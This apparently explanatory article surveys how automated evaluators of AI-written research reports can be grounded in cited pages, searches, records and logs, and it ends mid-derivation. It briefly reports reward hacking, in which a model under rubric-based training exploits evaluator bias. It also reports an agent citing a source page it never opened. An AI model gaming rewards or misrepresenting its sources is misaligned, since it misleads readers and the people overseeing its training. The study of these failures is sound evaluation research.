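# Grounding automated evaluators of machine-written reports in outside evidence

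## How an automated report writer uses an evaluator

A deep research agent is a program that takes a question, searches the web and writes a long report with citations, using one or more language models to read and write. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the scale of one such job at hundreds of web pages and more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of finished text. Few people who order a report that long will check it line by line, so many builders give part of the checking to a second language model, or to the same model under different instructions. This component is the evaluator, which papers often call a judge. It sends the rest of the system an evaluator signal, which can be a score, a preference between drafts, a verdict on one statement or a list of defects.

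An evaluator that sees only the report can detect a vague sentence or two paragraphs that disagree, but it has a much harder time detecting a wrong sales figure, because the report does not contain the right one. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the ordinary arrangement as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where the evaluator $J$ takes the text $x$ and any supplied context $C$ and returns a verdict $\hat{y}$. If the decisive fact is in neither $x$ nor $C$, the verdict depends on what the model learned in training. Builders can respond by adding verification context, which is material beyond the report and the task, such as the cited pages, a database or fresh search results. External grounding means making the verdict depend on such material, provided that neither the writing model nor the evaluator made it up.

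### From question to finished report

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the work of report-writing agents into planning, developing sub-questions, retrieving information and generating the report. Zhu and colleagues' system splits the work within those stages between two agents.

One agent builds a library. It breaks the topic into parts and records them in an index file, then searches, opens pages, saves the raw pages in an archive and writes notes. It cites an archived page for every statement in the notes. The index serves as a plan, which the agent rewrites as it reads. At the end of each working session, it reviews the library against a checklist and reopens any item with a gap or a conflict.

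The other agent, which writes the report, has no web access and treats the library as its only source of facts. It drafts an outline, then writes one section per session, because Zhu and colleagues observed that a report written in one go tends to read like a list of facts. It runs a checklist review after each section and reviews the whole report after the last one. A section that fails goes back to "in progress", and the report is released only when everything passes. The writing stage has no limit on the number of sessions.

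In this design, the agent that wrote the section also reviews it, so it may repeat its own misreadings. The writer also works from notes on the source. If the note-taker drops a qualification, the writer can follow the notes faithfully and still misreport the page, and a reviewer who compares the draft with the notes will miss the error.

In Microsoft's Researcher, one model plans, searches and drafts the report, and a different model reviews it (gauravanand, 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, Microsoft Copilot blog). The reviewing model checks the reliability of the sources, the completeness of the report and the evidence for each key claim, then writes the improved version itself. Microsoft reports a gain of 2.58 points in factual accuracy over its single-model version on a benchmark of 100 research tasks. That figure is Microsoft's own, and another language model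 did the grading, so the evidence that the reviewing model helps also depends on an automated evaluator.

### Support and truth

Evaluators that check facts usually work on claims. A claim is a statement that a reader can check by itself, usually a sentence or part of one. A checker can test whether the cited source supports the claim and also whether the claim is true.

The separation of these questions goes back to work on attribution at Google. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a statement $s$ is attributable to a passage $P$ if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The paper's running example is a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that Harrison was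 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the passage never mentions his age, because the hearer can do the subtraction. The bare sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until somebody fills in who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to, and the same is true of most sentences taken from a long report.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoided judging whether statements are factual. They took the source as given and left its quality to other measures. On this view, a source can support a claim even if the claim is false.

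In an invented example, a report on public transport contains the sentence "Electric bus sales in the region rose 40% in 2025 [4]". Source 4, a trade press release, gives that figure only for the first half of the year. Official statistics, which the report does not cite, give 22% for the whole year.

Researchers in fact verification, a field close to attribution, retrieve evidence for a claim and then classify how the two relate. They commonly use three verdicts: "supported" means that the evidence states or implies the claim, "contradicted" means that the claim cannot be true if the evidence is, and "not enough evidence" covers everything in between. Each verdict applies only to the evidence used to reach it. The bus sentence should get "not enough evidence" when checked against source 4, because six months of sales do not show what happened over a full year, but "contradicted" when checked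 against the official statistics. An evaluator with neither document has only a fluent sentence with a number and a citation, and no basis for rejecting it. One that only looks for "40%" on the cited page will wrongly return "supported".

Small changes to the example pull support and truth apart:

- "Rose 22% in 2025 [4]" would be accurate, and source 4 would not support it.
- "Rose 40% in the first half of 2025 [4]" would have full support. The annual figure could not refute it, since a weak second half would reconcile the two.
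- If the press release itself had claimed 40% for the whole year, the original sentence would pass any citation check (a test of whether the cited source supports the claim) and would still be false.

Real data also contain errors that an evaluator can detect only with the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages did not allow an estimate. This answer reads like proper caution, and an evaluator that was given only the answer passed it in three separate runs. When the evaluator was also given the passages, it flagged the answer because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

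### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

An evaluator can miss a bad claim, and it can raise a false alarm, which is a complaint about a correct one. Suppose that a report contains 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and that an evaluator produces these (invented) counts:

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags | 15 | 10 |
| Evaluator passes | 5 | 70 |

Recall is the share of wrong claims that the evaluator flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, here 15 of 25, or 60%. The other 10 flagged claims are false alarms. They make up 12.5% of the correct claims, so the evaluator passes the remaining 87.5%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of wrong claims flagged and the share of correct claims passed, or about 81%.

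Plain accuracy would be 85%, only five points more than an evaluator would get on the same report by passing everything without reading it. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) provides a real example. A strategy of always accepting would score 20 out of 30 on the paper's test items, but that strategy's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the expected value for any strategy that ignores the items' content.

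Precision also depends on the share of claims that are wrong, so precision figures from test sets with different shares of errors are not comparable. If only 4 of the 100 claims were wrong, an evaluator with the same error rates would flag 3 of them along with 12 correct ones. Its precision would drop from 60% to 20%, while its balanced accuracy would not change.

These numbers mean little until someone defines what counts as an error. If the figure in "rose 22% in 2025 [4]" is correct but source [4] doesn't support it, the sentence fails a citation check and passes a test of factual accuracy. Flagging it therefore improves an evaluator's recall when the standard is citation support, but counts as a false alarm when the standard is factual accuracy.

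### What the signal does, and what a mistake costs

*Ranking drafts.* A system can write several drafts and deliver the one that the evaluator scores highest. Only differences between drafts affect the ranking. If every draft contains the incorrect 40% figure, an evaluator that misses the error does not distort the ranking, but no ranking can remove the error either. If one draft has the correct 22% and another has 40%, and the evaluator scores the second higher for its smoother prose, the reader gets the worse report.

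*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests this use directly by checking whether scoring models can pick the best of two, three or four research reports. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) paired sound reports with copies containing one planted fault. The best of 14 models, scoring each report separately, rated the sound version higher in 47.5% of pairs. Ties counted as failures, so this is not quite as bad as a coin toss, but such an evaluator is a weak basis for choosing between drafts that differ mainly in one bad claim.

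A report writer can use an evaluator as a gate that decides whether a report is released. If the gate misses an error, the error reaches the reader. A false alarm delays the report, takes up a person's time or stops the report from being released. In *MIRA*, Wu, Tuo and colleagues (2026) built a gate that returns either OK or a warning with the observed value, the required value and a repair instruction for each failed condition. The writer may resubmit twice after the first rejection, and a third rejection ends the run. The conditions cover length, images and references. For example, a detailed report must cite at least eight sources, and each citation must match a page that the agent opened.

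As Wu and colleagues state, the gate does not check whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. In their sample report on Roman concrete, the gate rejected the first draft because three references were unreachable. It accepted the next draft, which cites one page for how cracks seal themselves, although the explanation is on another. The bus sentence would also pass, since source 4 exists and the agent has read it.

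Other gates do check content. The business-reporting system in *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) reruns the database query behind each number and suppresses any number it can't reproduce. This catches arithmetic errors but not a correct calculation from the wrong definition, which is close to what went wrong with the buses.

The two kinds of mistake at a gate are rarely equally harmful. In *AGO AI Quality Gate*, Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026) describe a gate for new versions of question-answering systems at an IT consultancy. An unnecessary review takes up a consultant's time, while a missed deterioration causes an incident in production, so they accept more unnecessary reviews to avoid missing deteriorations. Their gate has four outcomes (promote, manual review, block, not evaluable), and missing evidence can never lead to promotion. A gate for reports could likewise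 withhold approval from a claim marked "not enough evidence" and send it to a person.

When an evaluator guides revision, its feedback goes back to the writer, which changes the text. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) models this process as $r_t = A(q, r_1, f_1, \dots, r_{t-1}, f_{t-1})$, where the agent $A$ produces draft $r_t$ from the question $q$ and all earlier drafts and feedback. It finds that current agents revise unreliably even when the feedback comes from a user. A missed error leaves the draft no worse, but a false alarm does more harm than at a gate because it leads the writer to change something correct. A writer that receives a complaint about an accurate 22% may delete the figure, make it vague or replace it with the 40% from the press release, and the next round starts from the damaged version. Precision therefore matters more in revision than at a gate backed by a human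 reviewer. The form of the feedback also matters, because a score alone doesn't show the writer what to fix.

*Serving as a training reward.* Developers can also use the score to train the writing model. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), an evaluator grades a report from 0 to 4 on each item of a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the grades feed the reward. Mistakes now outlast the report that occasioned them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score as

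$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is real quality, $B$ is the evaluator's systematic bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. Noise tends to average out over many training examples. Bias does not, and a model under training can raise its reward by catering to $B$ and leaving $r_{\text{true}}$ where it was. An evaluator that credits any sentence with a number and a bracketed citation will, with enough training, get a great many such sentences.

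Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on medical and scientific answers, which are much shorter than research reports. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training evaluator had newly credited and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak evaluator, this share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions during training, while with a strong one it stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel also consists of language models, so its rejections are disagreements with better evaluators, not proven errors. However, a separate medical benchmark supports this result, because the model trained against the weak evaluator peaked early and later lost a quarter of its gain.

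About a third of the wrongly credited criteria had several parts, and the evaluator accepted an answer that met only some of them. In another fifth, it accepted an answer that was merely on the right topic. The bus sentence fits this pattern rather well.

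## The kinds of outside evidence an evaluator can be given

You et al. argue that an evaluator confined to the supplied text can lack two things it needs to reach a verdict. One is the state of the world, such as the contents of a file, the rows of a database or what a web page displays today. The other is a fact that its model never learned or learned in an outdated version, such as the current prescribing information for a drug. They add that such an evaluator may mark down a valid approach merely because the model has not encountered it before.

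Their remedy is an evaluator that gathers evidence before it decides:

$$e_{t+1} = \mathrm{update}(e_t, a_t, o_t), \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{verdict}(e_T)$$

The evaluator keeps a record $e_t$, which starts with the report and any supplied context. At step $t$ it uses the record to choose an action $a_t$, such as opening a page or running a query, and adds the resulting observation $o_t$ to the record. After the last step $T$, it derives its verdict $\hat{y}$ from the full record. This definition is wider than external grounding, which depends on where $o_t$ comes from. If the action is to ask another model to criticise a draft verdict, $o_t$ is only more model output.

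You et al. compared small evaluators on three benchmarks of paired answers and found no consistent advantage for those that act over those that only reason. On JudgeBench, which tests whether an evaluator can pick the correct one of two answers, the best acting evaluator scored 66.7% and the best reasoning-only evaluator scored 67.7%. These benchmarks only partly test the search for evidence, so the result is weak evidence about reports whose errors can't be detected without a source.

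### Cited pages, retrieved pages and independent search

The sources a report cites are the easiest evidence to collect, because the report lists them. A program splits the report into claims, fetches each linked page and gives the evaluator one claim with the text of one page. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) has the evaluator return 1 if the page supports the facts in the claim, and 0 if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them unverifiable. A 0 therefore doesn't show whether the claim is wrong or the page is vague. The evaluator also rates the page's relevance, which the instructions define partly as providing supporting information. This overlap with the support score was the most frequent source of disagreement between evaluators about relevance. They disagreed over pages that covered the right topic but had the wrong facts.

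The evaluator in *CompareDR* (2026) gives separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. It may use only the sources the report cited to judge the citation, but it may use all the evidence it has to judge the fact. Its instructions forbid it to use an additional source to make up for a failed citation, or to treat a page it could not fetch as a contradiction.

A citation check can't reveal that the source is wrong. The report's writer chose the source, and the publisher may have changed the page since. Checking only that a link works and that its page is on topic reveals even less. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports from 14 models and found that they consistently linked to working pages on the right topic, but every provider's reports scored lowest on what the paper calls factual accuracy.

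A research system usually opens more pages than it cites, and a builder with access to the system can give the evaluator all of them. The evaluator can then tell an invented claim from a sound one with the wrong footnote. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record their evidence, defines the two faults for a document $d$ and a claim $c$:

$$\text{citation error} = \text{cited}(d,c) \wedge \neg\,\text{supported}(d,c)$$

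$$\text{attribution gap} = \text{supported}(d,c) \wedge \neg\,\text{cited}(d,c)$$

Attribution gaps are common. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok claim by claim. Depending on the platform and setting, between 14% and 53% of all claims were supported by a page the search had returned but not by any cited page. An evaluator given only the cited pages would have marked those claims unsupported. The claims may still have come from the model's training rather than from the returned pages.

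The retrieved material may also include what other agents wrote. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human annotators compared report sentences with the planning agent's plan, the research agents' one-page notes and a numbered list of checked web addresses. Such material can show at which stage an error entered, but plans and notes are model output and may already contain the error. Even the raw pages depend on the writer's choice of search terms.

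Independent search removes the evaluator's dependence on the sources the writer opened. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives a checking agent live web access and has it identify the document's central quantitative claim, search for evidence for or against it, and find out whether the institution named as the source publishes such work. An evaluator that worked this way could find the official bus statistics even though the writer never opened them.

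In that procedure, however, the agent labels a document as misleading if neither its searches nor its training memory corroborates the figure. On an ordinary report, this rule would wrongly flag many obscure but correct figures, and relying on memory brings back the model's own beliefs. *CompareDR* allows a safer verdict, "insufficient material". Independent search also lets anyone who can get a page to rank well influence the evaluator, and several of the pages it finds may copy the same press release.

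### Answers prepared in advance and checks that a program runs

References, nuggets and expert rubrics are usually written before the evaluation starts, and often before the report exists. They work well for finding omissions. If a nugget specifies the annual growth in electric bus sales, the evaluator can tell when a report leaves that figure out. An evaluator that only checks the report claim by claim would miss the omission, because there is no claim to check. But a reference goes out of date, and it doesn't help with claims that its author did not foresee, of which a long report contains many.

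A rubric may contain no facts. The criterion "explains the causes of the change", for example, doesn't list the causes, so the evaluator needs another source for them. If a language model wrote the reference answer from memory, the evaluator has only another model's opinion and no outside evidence. A reference answer written by an expert includes any mistakes the expert made, and a model trained on it can reproduce it without doing the research.

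In an executed check, the evaluator runs a program to look up an identifier, repeat a calculation or query a database. *FundingClaw* (2026), a system that writes grant proposals, applies such a check to references. Its evaluator picks five key references that accompany quantitative claims and looks for them in arXiv, Semantic Scholar or DBLP, three large catalogues of research papers. It gives full marks if it finds at least four, half marks for three and nothing for fewer, and it may never give full marks without confirmation from a logged search. This check catches invented papers but not real papers that are unrelated to the claims they accompany.

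An evaluator can find errors by recalculating a report's figures, without any new document. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written share analysis that assumes revenue growth of 8% a year, but its table shows revenue rising from \$128.7 billion in 2022 to \$250.0 billion in 2029, which is just under 10% a year. The calculation shows that the growth rates conflict, but not which is the better forecast.

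To check a number against a database, the evaluator first has to find the right entry. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) compares the numbers in papers written by AI research agents with the records of their experiments. Those records hold thousands of machine-written entries, many with the same value for different quantities, and according to the paper, the main difficulty is establishing which entry a sentence refers to. The bus sentence has the same problem on a small scale, since the 40% is on record but for a different period. The result of running a check also depends on whoever wrote the query and whoever maintains the data.

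### Financial records as a test of reports

*Deep FinResearch Bench* shows what official records and later outcomes can add. Haque and colleagues at JPMorganChase collected 100 professional share analyses from two research firms, covering 25 large US companies and two quarters of fiscal year 2025. They had research agents from OpenAI, Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Perplexity write reports on the same companies as of closely matched dates.

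To score the forecasts, they used the results that the companies later reported. For $n$ companies, with actual value $A_i$ and forecast $F_i$, the error is

$$\text{SMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|A_i - F_i|}{(|A_i| + |F_i|)/2}$$

The first firm's analysts had an overall error of 17.1%, barely better than Grok's 17.5%, and Perplexity was last with 27.6%. The analysts did much better than the best agent on revenue, with an error of 10.6% against 18.7%, but much worse than Gemini on free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment), with 51.9% against 9.5%.

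Rankings based on share prices were less stable. After six months, 40.0% of that firm's price targets had come true, compared with 57.1% of Gemini's. The firm's buy and sell recommendations predicted the direction of the share price correctly 64.5% of the time at three months and 53.3% at six, while the figure for OpenAI's agent rose from 63.3% to 76.9%. With so few companies, a few price movements can change the ranking. A writer cannot forge a later share price, but the price also reflects luck and arrives months too late to help decide whether to accept a report today.

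The agents wrote their reports after the analysts had published, and in some cases after the companies had announced their results. Haque and colleagues instructed the agents to use nothing later than the analysts' publication date, and they confirmed that nearly all citations complied. However, an agent could still have used later information without citing it.

The benchmark also compares individual claims with the pages they cite, so its "factuality rate" measures how often the cited pages support the claims. On reports that followed the first firm's format, the rate ranged from 86.0% for OpenAI's agent to 53.2% for Grok. The benchmark separately counts claims that the evaluator could not verify because the link was generic, changeable or inaccessible. When Gemini followed the second firm's format, its factuality rate fell from 69.6% to 45.0%, but the share of claims missing from the cited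 page also fell, from 17.3% to 11.7%. The decline in factuality came entirely from claims with unverifiable links, which rose from 13.1% to 43.3%. A yes-or-no evaluator would have made it look as if Gemini had begun to invent far more claims.

Three of the paper's cases show how support and truth come apart in practice:

- One report states that the UK competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The cited government page gives 3 November as the closing date, so the citation check catches the error.
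- Another puts the value of Synopsys's purchase of Ansys, a software company, at about \$35 billion. The figure is correct, but the link leads nowhere, and a public web archive has no trace that the page ever existed.
- A third gives Amazon about 10.6 billion shares. Other evidence confirms this, while the cited page doesn't mention the number of shares.

The analysts' own reports often lack citations, so Haque and colleagues had GPT-5.2 search the web for each claim. For the first firm, it verified 75.9% of claims and classed 4.7% as errors, allowing figures to be off by up to 1%. It flagged, for example, a claim that Johnson & Johnson bought Momenta Pharmaceuticals for \$6 billion, because a filing implies \$6.5 billion. The researchers checked some of the supposed errors and found that most came from rounding or conflicting evidence. Even with the right record, an evaluator can raise a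 false alarm if its tolerance is too strict for the way people round figures.

### The writer's log and an expert's ruling

A log of searches and tool calls shows what the writer did. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a report on sustainability ratings cites a Volkswagen web page as its "primary source" for six ratings. The log contains 25 failed requests for similar addresses but no request for the cited one. The numbers must have come from search snippets or from the model's memory, and the citation looks real enough to pass a superficial check. An evaluator can't tell from the log whether the ratings are correct.

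Logs can also be used to check the evaluator itself. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) audited agents that check biomedical claims. An agent built on Gemma, an open model from Google, correctly ruled that the literature supports a claim about a signalling pathway in dying nerve cells, but the sentence it cited is about how microbe size is sensed and provides no evidence for the claim. Anyone scoring only the verdicts would have counted this as a successful evidence-based check.

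A log is more trustworthy when the platform records each request automatically, because the writing model then has little opportunity to alter it. If the model summarises its own work instead, that summary must itself be checked. *From Agent Traces to Trust* makes this distinction part of its definitions by treating a citation as the agent's declaration of support, which someone else has to verify.

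A human expert can recognise a misused definition, look in the right place for a figure and weigh conflicting sources, but this takes time. In preliminary work for *Deep FinResearch Bench*, grading one report took each annotator tens of hours. Professional fact-checkers have already published many rulings, and a common markup standard, ClaimReview, makes the claim and the verdict machine-readable. However, *From Articles to Premises* (2026) explains that fact-checkers rarely mark up the evidence behind the verdict, because of the extra work. An evaluator that finds a ruling of "false" on a claim about last year's bus sales therefore cannot tell whether the reason applies to this year's. Experts also make mistakes and can have interests of their own.

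### The bus sentence under eight kinds of evidence

The example needs a few more invented details. Besides source 4, the writer opened one news article, which repeats the half-year figure. An expert prepared a list of nuggets about charging stations and the end of diesel purchases. The human expert who rules on the sentence has seen the report and the press release but has not looked up the statistics.

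| Evidence given to the evaluator | Verdict on "rose 40% in 2025 [4]" | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Cited source | Not enough evidence | The 40% covers only the first half of the year |
| Everything the writer retrieved | Not enough evidence | The news article has the same half-year figure |
| Independent search | Contradicted | Official statistics give 22% for the year |
| Reference or nuggets | None | The list contains nothing about sales |
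| Executed checks | Pass | The link works, and the half-year sales in source 4 do give 40% |
| Official records | Contradicted | The figure for the year is 22% |
| Log of the writer's work | None on the figure | The writer opened source 4 and never opened the statistics |
| Expert's ruling | Not enough evidence | The period is wrong, and the statistics office should have the annual figure |

With the cited page, the evaluator can flag the sentence, and the writer can correct it by changing "in 2025" to "in the first half of 2025". To supply the annual figure, the evaluator needs the official statistics, which it can search for or be given. The executed checks pass the sentence because everything they test is correct. The nugget list poses a less obvious risk, because a program that treats "no objection" as approval would pass the sentence based on a document about charging stations.

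### Giving some evidence more weight

*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) proposes a rule for combining several kinds of evidence when evaluating diagnostic reports. In these reports, one agent writes up the cause of a computer system fault that several other agents have investigated. A reading from a monitoring tool supports a claim better than a plausible inference does, but the usual scores count both equally.

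In GSAR the evaluator sorts the claims into four classes. Grounded claims have support, ungrounded claims lack it, and contradicted claims conflict with the evidence. Complementary claims offer another perspective that neither repeats nor contradicts the rest. The evaluator also gives each claim one of eight evidence types, and each type has a weight. By default a direct match with a tool's output counts 1.0, specific data 0.95, a complementary finding 0.85, negative evidence (the records do not mention something) 0.70 and inference 0.60. If $G$, $U$, $X$ and $K$ are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims, the score is

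$$S = \frac{G + K}{G + K + U + \rho X}$$

with $\rho = 0.5$. A report that scores 0.80 or more goes out. Between 0.65 and 0.80, an agent rewrites the summary from the same evidence. Below 0.65, the system revises its plan and investigates again, which costs far more. The system may do this twice, and a report that still fails goes out with a flag that marks it as degraded. The evaluator can also abstain, which leads to a new plan.

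Kamelhar works through a report with five claims. The first two are that a processor reached 97% load at 14:02 (grounded, 1.0) and that requests dropped at the same time (grounded, 0.95). The third is that a runaway background job was the likely cause (ungrounded, 0.60), and the fourth is that a regional network fault is also plausible (complementary, 0.85). A later log contradicts the fifth claim, that the overload was brief (contradicted, 0.60). The score is $2.80 / 3.70 \approx 0.76$, so the system rewrites the summary.

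Because $\rho$ halves the weight of contradicted claims in the denominator, a contradicted claim lowers the score less than an ungrounded one. Without the later log, the claim that the overload was brief would be ungrounded, and the score would be $2.80 / 4.00 = 0.70$. Oddly, adding the log, which shows that the claim is false, raises the score. Contradicted claims would lower the score more than ungrounded ones only if $\rho$ were above 1, which Kamelhar's definition rules out.

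Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public set of short claims paired with Wikipedia sentences, and not on real diagnostic reports. In a comparison on 200 claims, GSAR caught 24% of the refuted claims with GPT-5.4 as the evaluator and 6% with Claude Opus 4.7. RAGAS, a standard measure of the share of statements that retrieved text supports, caught 63% with GPT-5.4. HHEM, a classifier whose training data included FEVER, caught all of them. Kamelhar attributes the gap to the benchmark, because GSAR labels many refuted claims "ungrounded", and argues that the method is meant to choose the next action. Even for that purpose, a system that often fails to recognise contradictions has a poor basis for choosing.

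The main evidence for the complementary class is also weaker than it looks. With Opus 4.7, GSAR accepted 100 of the 200 claims, but only 18 after Kamelhar merged "complementary" into "ungrounded". This shows that the class increases acceptances, but it doesn't show that the extra acceptances were right, because FEVER's labels include no complementary claims. In a later run on 1,000 claims, the merge lowered Opus's acceptance rate by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 41 in the smaller run.

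To get closer to real use, Kamelhar had a model write short summaries that deliberately included an unsupported inference and a confident overstatement. GSAR with GPT-5.4 accepted 135 of 200. Opus 4.7 independently graded a sample of 50 and gave them an average of 1.5 out of 5. Its grades correlated with GSAR's scores at −0.24, with a margin of error that just includes zero, compared with +0.53 on single claims. The disagreement arose partly because GPT-5.4 often accepted "the passages do not mention X" as grounded negative evidence, which raised the scores of summaries that also contained fabrications. Opus 4.7 is also a language model, so this is a disagreement between models, but it occurred in the setting for which Kamelhar designed the method.

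The weights reflect how much a builder trusts a type of evidence and don't test the particular item. As Kamelhar acknowledges, a forged tool output gets the highest weight if an attacker can insert it.

### Who chose the evidence

Evidence can be one-sided even when all of it is genuine. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that writes fact-checking articles and adds missing citations afterwards. For each factual sentence without a citation, a program shortlists the most similar passages in the evidence collection and attaches one if a model trained to recognise implication classifies it as implying the sentence. The citation may well be accurate, but the program searched for a passage to fit the sentence, so a later citation check of the same kind would largely repeat that selection.

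Evidence gathered by the writer is external to the evaluator but not to the writer. The more decisions the writer made about the evidence, the less independent it is. An evaluator given the writer's notes depends on how the writer read its sources, which sources it chose and what it searched for. Cited pages remove the dependence on the writer's reading, and the full set of retrieved pages also removes the dependence on which pages it chose to cite, though the writer's searches still limit that set. An evaluator that runs its own search avoids this limit, but it will share some of the writer's habits if the model that wrote the report also chooses the search terms. Official records that a builder selected before the report existed do not depend on the writer at all.

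The sources must also be independent of one another. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) checks an answer in layers. In the lowest, a claim passes if it cites an existing document on the right topic. Higher layers require two or more independent sources and check how the answer handles conflicts between them.

If the press release in the bus example itself claimed 40% for the whole year, trade websites would probably repeat the figure. The cited page, the other pages the writer opened and much of what an independent search returned would then agree with the sentence, but all of them would be relying on the same press office. An evaluator that counted agreeing pages would be more confident than one that read only the press release, and just as wrong, unless its search also found the statistics office's figures.

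## Why a model's agreement with itself is not outside evidence

Ten websites that copy one press release count as one piece of evidence. Ten answers from one language model can have the same weakness, because they all draw on the same training. Developers still often treat agreement among repeated answers, which researchers call self-consistency, as a sign that the answers are correct. Measuring this agreement requires only extra calls to the model, without a search or an outside source.

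### How the consistency methods work

Majority voting over sampled answers is the simplest method. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) prompts a model to reason in steps, samples a varied set of reasoning paths, and keeps only the most common final answer. The method requires no human labels, extra training or second model, and it improved all four models in the paper on every task. It suits arithmetic because correct paths all end at the same number, while slips tend to lead to different ones. An evaluator can do the same by judging a claim five times and returning the most common verdict.

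A long passage has no single final answer to count, so *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) has the model write several more versions and compares each original sentence with them. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, summarise the premise that samples should agree on a fact the model has learned, so disagreement suggests invention. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists several ways to compare the versions, including matching short word sequences, putting the same questions to each version, using a model trained to recognise implication, and prompting a language model. Prompting worked best but needed a lot of computation. The test set was narrow, with 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people.

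One module of a later detector, *SelfCheck-Eval*, uses word frequencies to flag a response as suspicious if its words are improbable given the other samples. This method assumes that invented content looks unusual beside typical answers, but an error that the model makes every time will look typical.

Semantic entropy deals with the problem that two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect invented answers. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and calculates the entropy of the groups:

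$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Suppose we ask a model ten times how much electric bus sales rose in 2025. If five answers are 40%, three are 22% and two are 15%, the entropy is about 1.5 bits, which is a warning. If all ten are 40%, the entropy is zero. But a model that saw many copies of a mistaken press release during training could easily answer 40% all ten times.

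Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, a subset of hallucinations that they define as arbitrary and incorrect. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* similarly describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or mutually inconsistent across samples. By definition, Farquhar and colleagues' method does not cover errors that a model repeats reliably.

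A panel of evaluators combines votes from several models instead of calling one model repeatedly. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed one large evaluator across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel also showed less bias towards output from its members' own families. Different models have had at least partly different training, so it is more reasonable to treat their votes as independent than five samples from one model.

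Agreement among the statements within one text is even weaker evidence. A report can be consistent and still be wrong throughout. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, adding a contradiction detector did not make up for missing sources.

### One input, two states of the world

Let $z$ be the evaluator's full input, which consists of the claim and any context. Suppose two states of the world, $w_1$ and $w_2$, lead to the same $z$, but the evaluator should accept the claim in $w_1$ and reject it in $w_2$. The bus sentence is an example when the evaluator has no documents, because "rose 40% in 2025" reads the same whether the official figure is 40% or 22%.

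If the evaluator accepts the claim with probability $q$ in one state, it accepts it with the same probability in the other, since its input does not differ. It is right with probability $q$ in $w_1$ and $1-q$ in $w_2$. Its mean accuracy over the two states is

$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Sampling the evaluator repeatedly changes $q$ but leaves its mean accuracy across $w_1$ and $w_2$ at one half. If a single call accepts the claim 90% of the time, a majority of five calls accepts it 99.1% of the time. The evaluator then looks almost perfectly stable, but it is right 99.1% of the time in $w_1$ and 0.9% of the time in $w_2$. Any other way of combining the calls also produces some probability of acceptance, so the mean accuracy is still one half.

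When one state is more likely than the other, the evaluator can raise its plain accuracy by guessing the more likely one, but its balanced accuracy is still 0.5.

Information theory has a general form of this result, the data-processing inequality. Let $W$ be the state of the world, $Z$ the evaluator's input and $V$ its verdict. If $V$ depends on $W$ only through $Z$, then

$$I(W;V) \le I(W;Z)$$

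where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Processing an input can't add information about the world to it, and asking the same model again is a form of processing.

Kumar and colleagues combine the inequality with a theorem from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms control themselves. In the form they use, an evaluator may treat two situations alike only if both deserve the same verdict. In their house-extension example, refusing to give an estimate would be correct if the retrieved passages contained no cost information, and wrong if they gave a price range. An evaluator that saw only the answer could not tell these situations apart. Kumar and colleagues use the inequality to explain their results, but they did not estimate any information-theoretic quantity, so their experiments do not test it directly.

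The derivation has an important exception. An evaluator also has the facts stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, the bound becomes

$$I(W;V) \le I(W;Z,\theta)$$

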